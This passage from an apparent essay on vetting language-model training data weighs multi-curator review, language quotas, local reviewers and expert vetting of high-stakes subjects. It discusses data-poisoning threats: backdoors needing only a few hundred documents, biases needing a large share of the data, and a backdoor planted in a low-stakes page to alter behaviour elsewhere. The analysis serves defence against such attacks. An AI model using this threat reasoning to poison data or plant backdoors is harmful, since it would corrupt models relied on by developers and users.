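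Strict vetting would probably increase this dependence, because few organisations can afford to review billions of tokens. Dividing the work among several curators limits the damage from one failure, but it makes only some attacks less likely to succeed. If each of ten curators independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

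| Attack | Chance with one curator | Chance with ten |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor that needs a few hundred documents from any source | 5% | 40% |
| A bias that needs 40% of the dataset | 5% | 0.1% |

Adding curators therefore helps against attacks that must poison a certain share of the data, but increases the risk from attacks that need only a fixed number of documents. The developer could instead require two curators to approve each document. If their failures were independent, the chance that both were compromised would be 0.25%. But the dataset would then contain only documents that both could judge, which would hurt small languages and specialist subjects most.

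### Ways to keep more of the text

The simplest remedy is a quota, which keeps the same share of each language or subject instead of applying one threshold to everything. If Hong and colleagues had kept the top 30% of images captioned in each language, English captions would have stayed at 35.5% of the dataset. SAGE provides some evidence for a similar rule when choosing reference examples, since it wrongly removed far fewer clean images when those examples covered every category.

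A quota does not correct the ranking within each language, so a filter could still favour formal writing. A quota can also force a curator to accept weaker text where good text is scarce, and an attacker would know where standards were lowest. Exempting small languages from filtering has the same drawback. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes how the developers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, filtered out toxic text in nine languages but not in small ones. This preserved coverage but gave the small languages less protection.

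Local reviewers would deal with the problem more directly. The native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues agreed substantially on whether a text contained features of African American Language (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and whether a native speaker had written it (0.62). They agreed much less on whether a text was suitable for a language model to produce (0.19), and no more than chance would produce on whether it was a harmful stereotype (−0.02). One local reviewer may therefore be enough to recognise genuine writing, but judging what is acceptable takes several people.

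Small languages are also cheaper to review in full. The Nepali text that the developers of Arkios found would take 209,000 hours to read, or about 116 person-years, and would cost about $10.5 million at $50 an hour. Finding reviewers may be harder than paying them, but it is possible on a small scale. Dodge and colleagues cite a project in which 51 volunteers, who together spoke 70 languages, checked samples from five multilingual collections.

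Another option is to have experts vet only subjects where errors do the most harm, such as medicine and law, and to filter the rest by machine. This preserves most of the coverage and uses experts where they are best at spotting false statements. However, an attacker could plant a backdoor in a low-stakes document, such as a cookery page, and use it to change the model's behaviour on other subjects.

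A developer can also use vetted text as a guide for selecting more text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends this because small, high-quality sets are usually too uniform to train on directly. But the vetted text has to cover the languages and styles the developer wants to keep, or the filter will leave out the same ones on a much larger scale.
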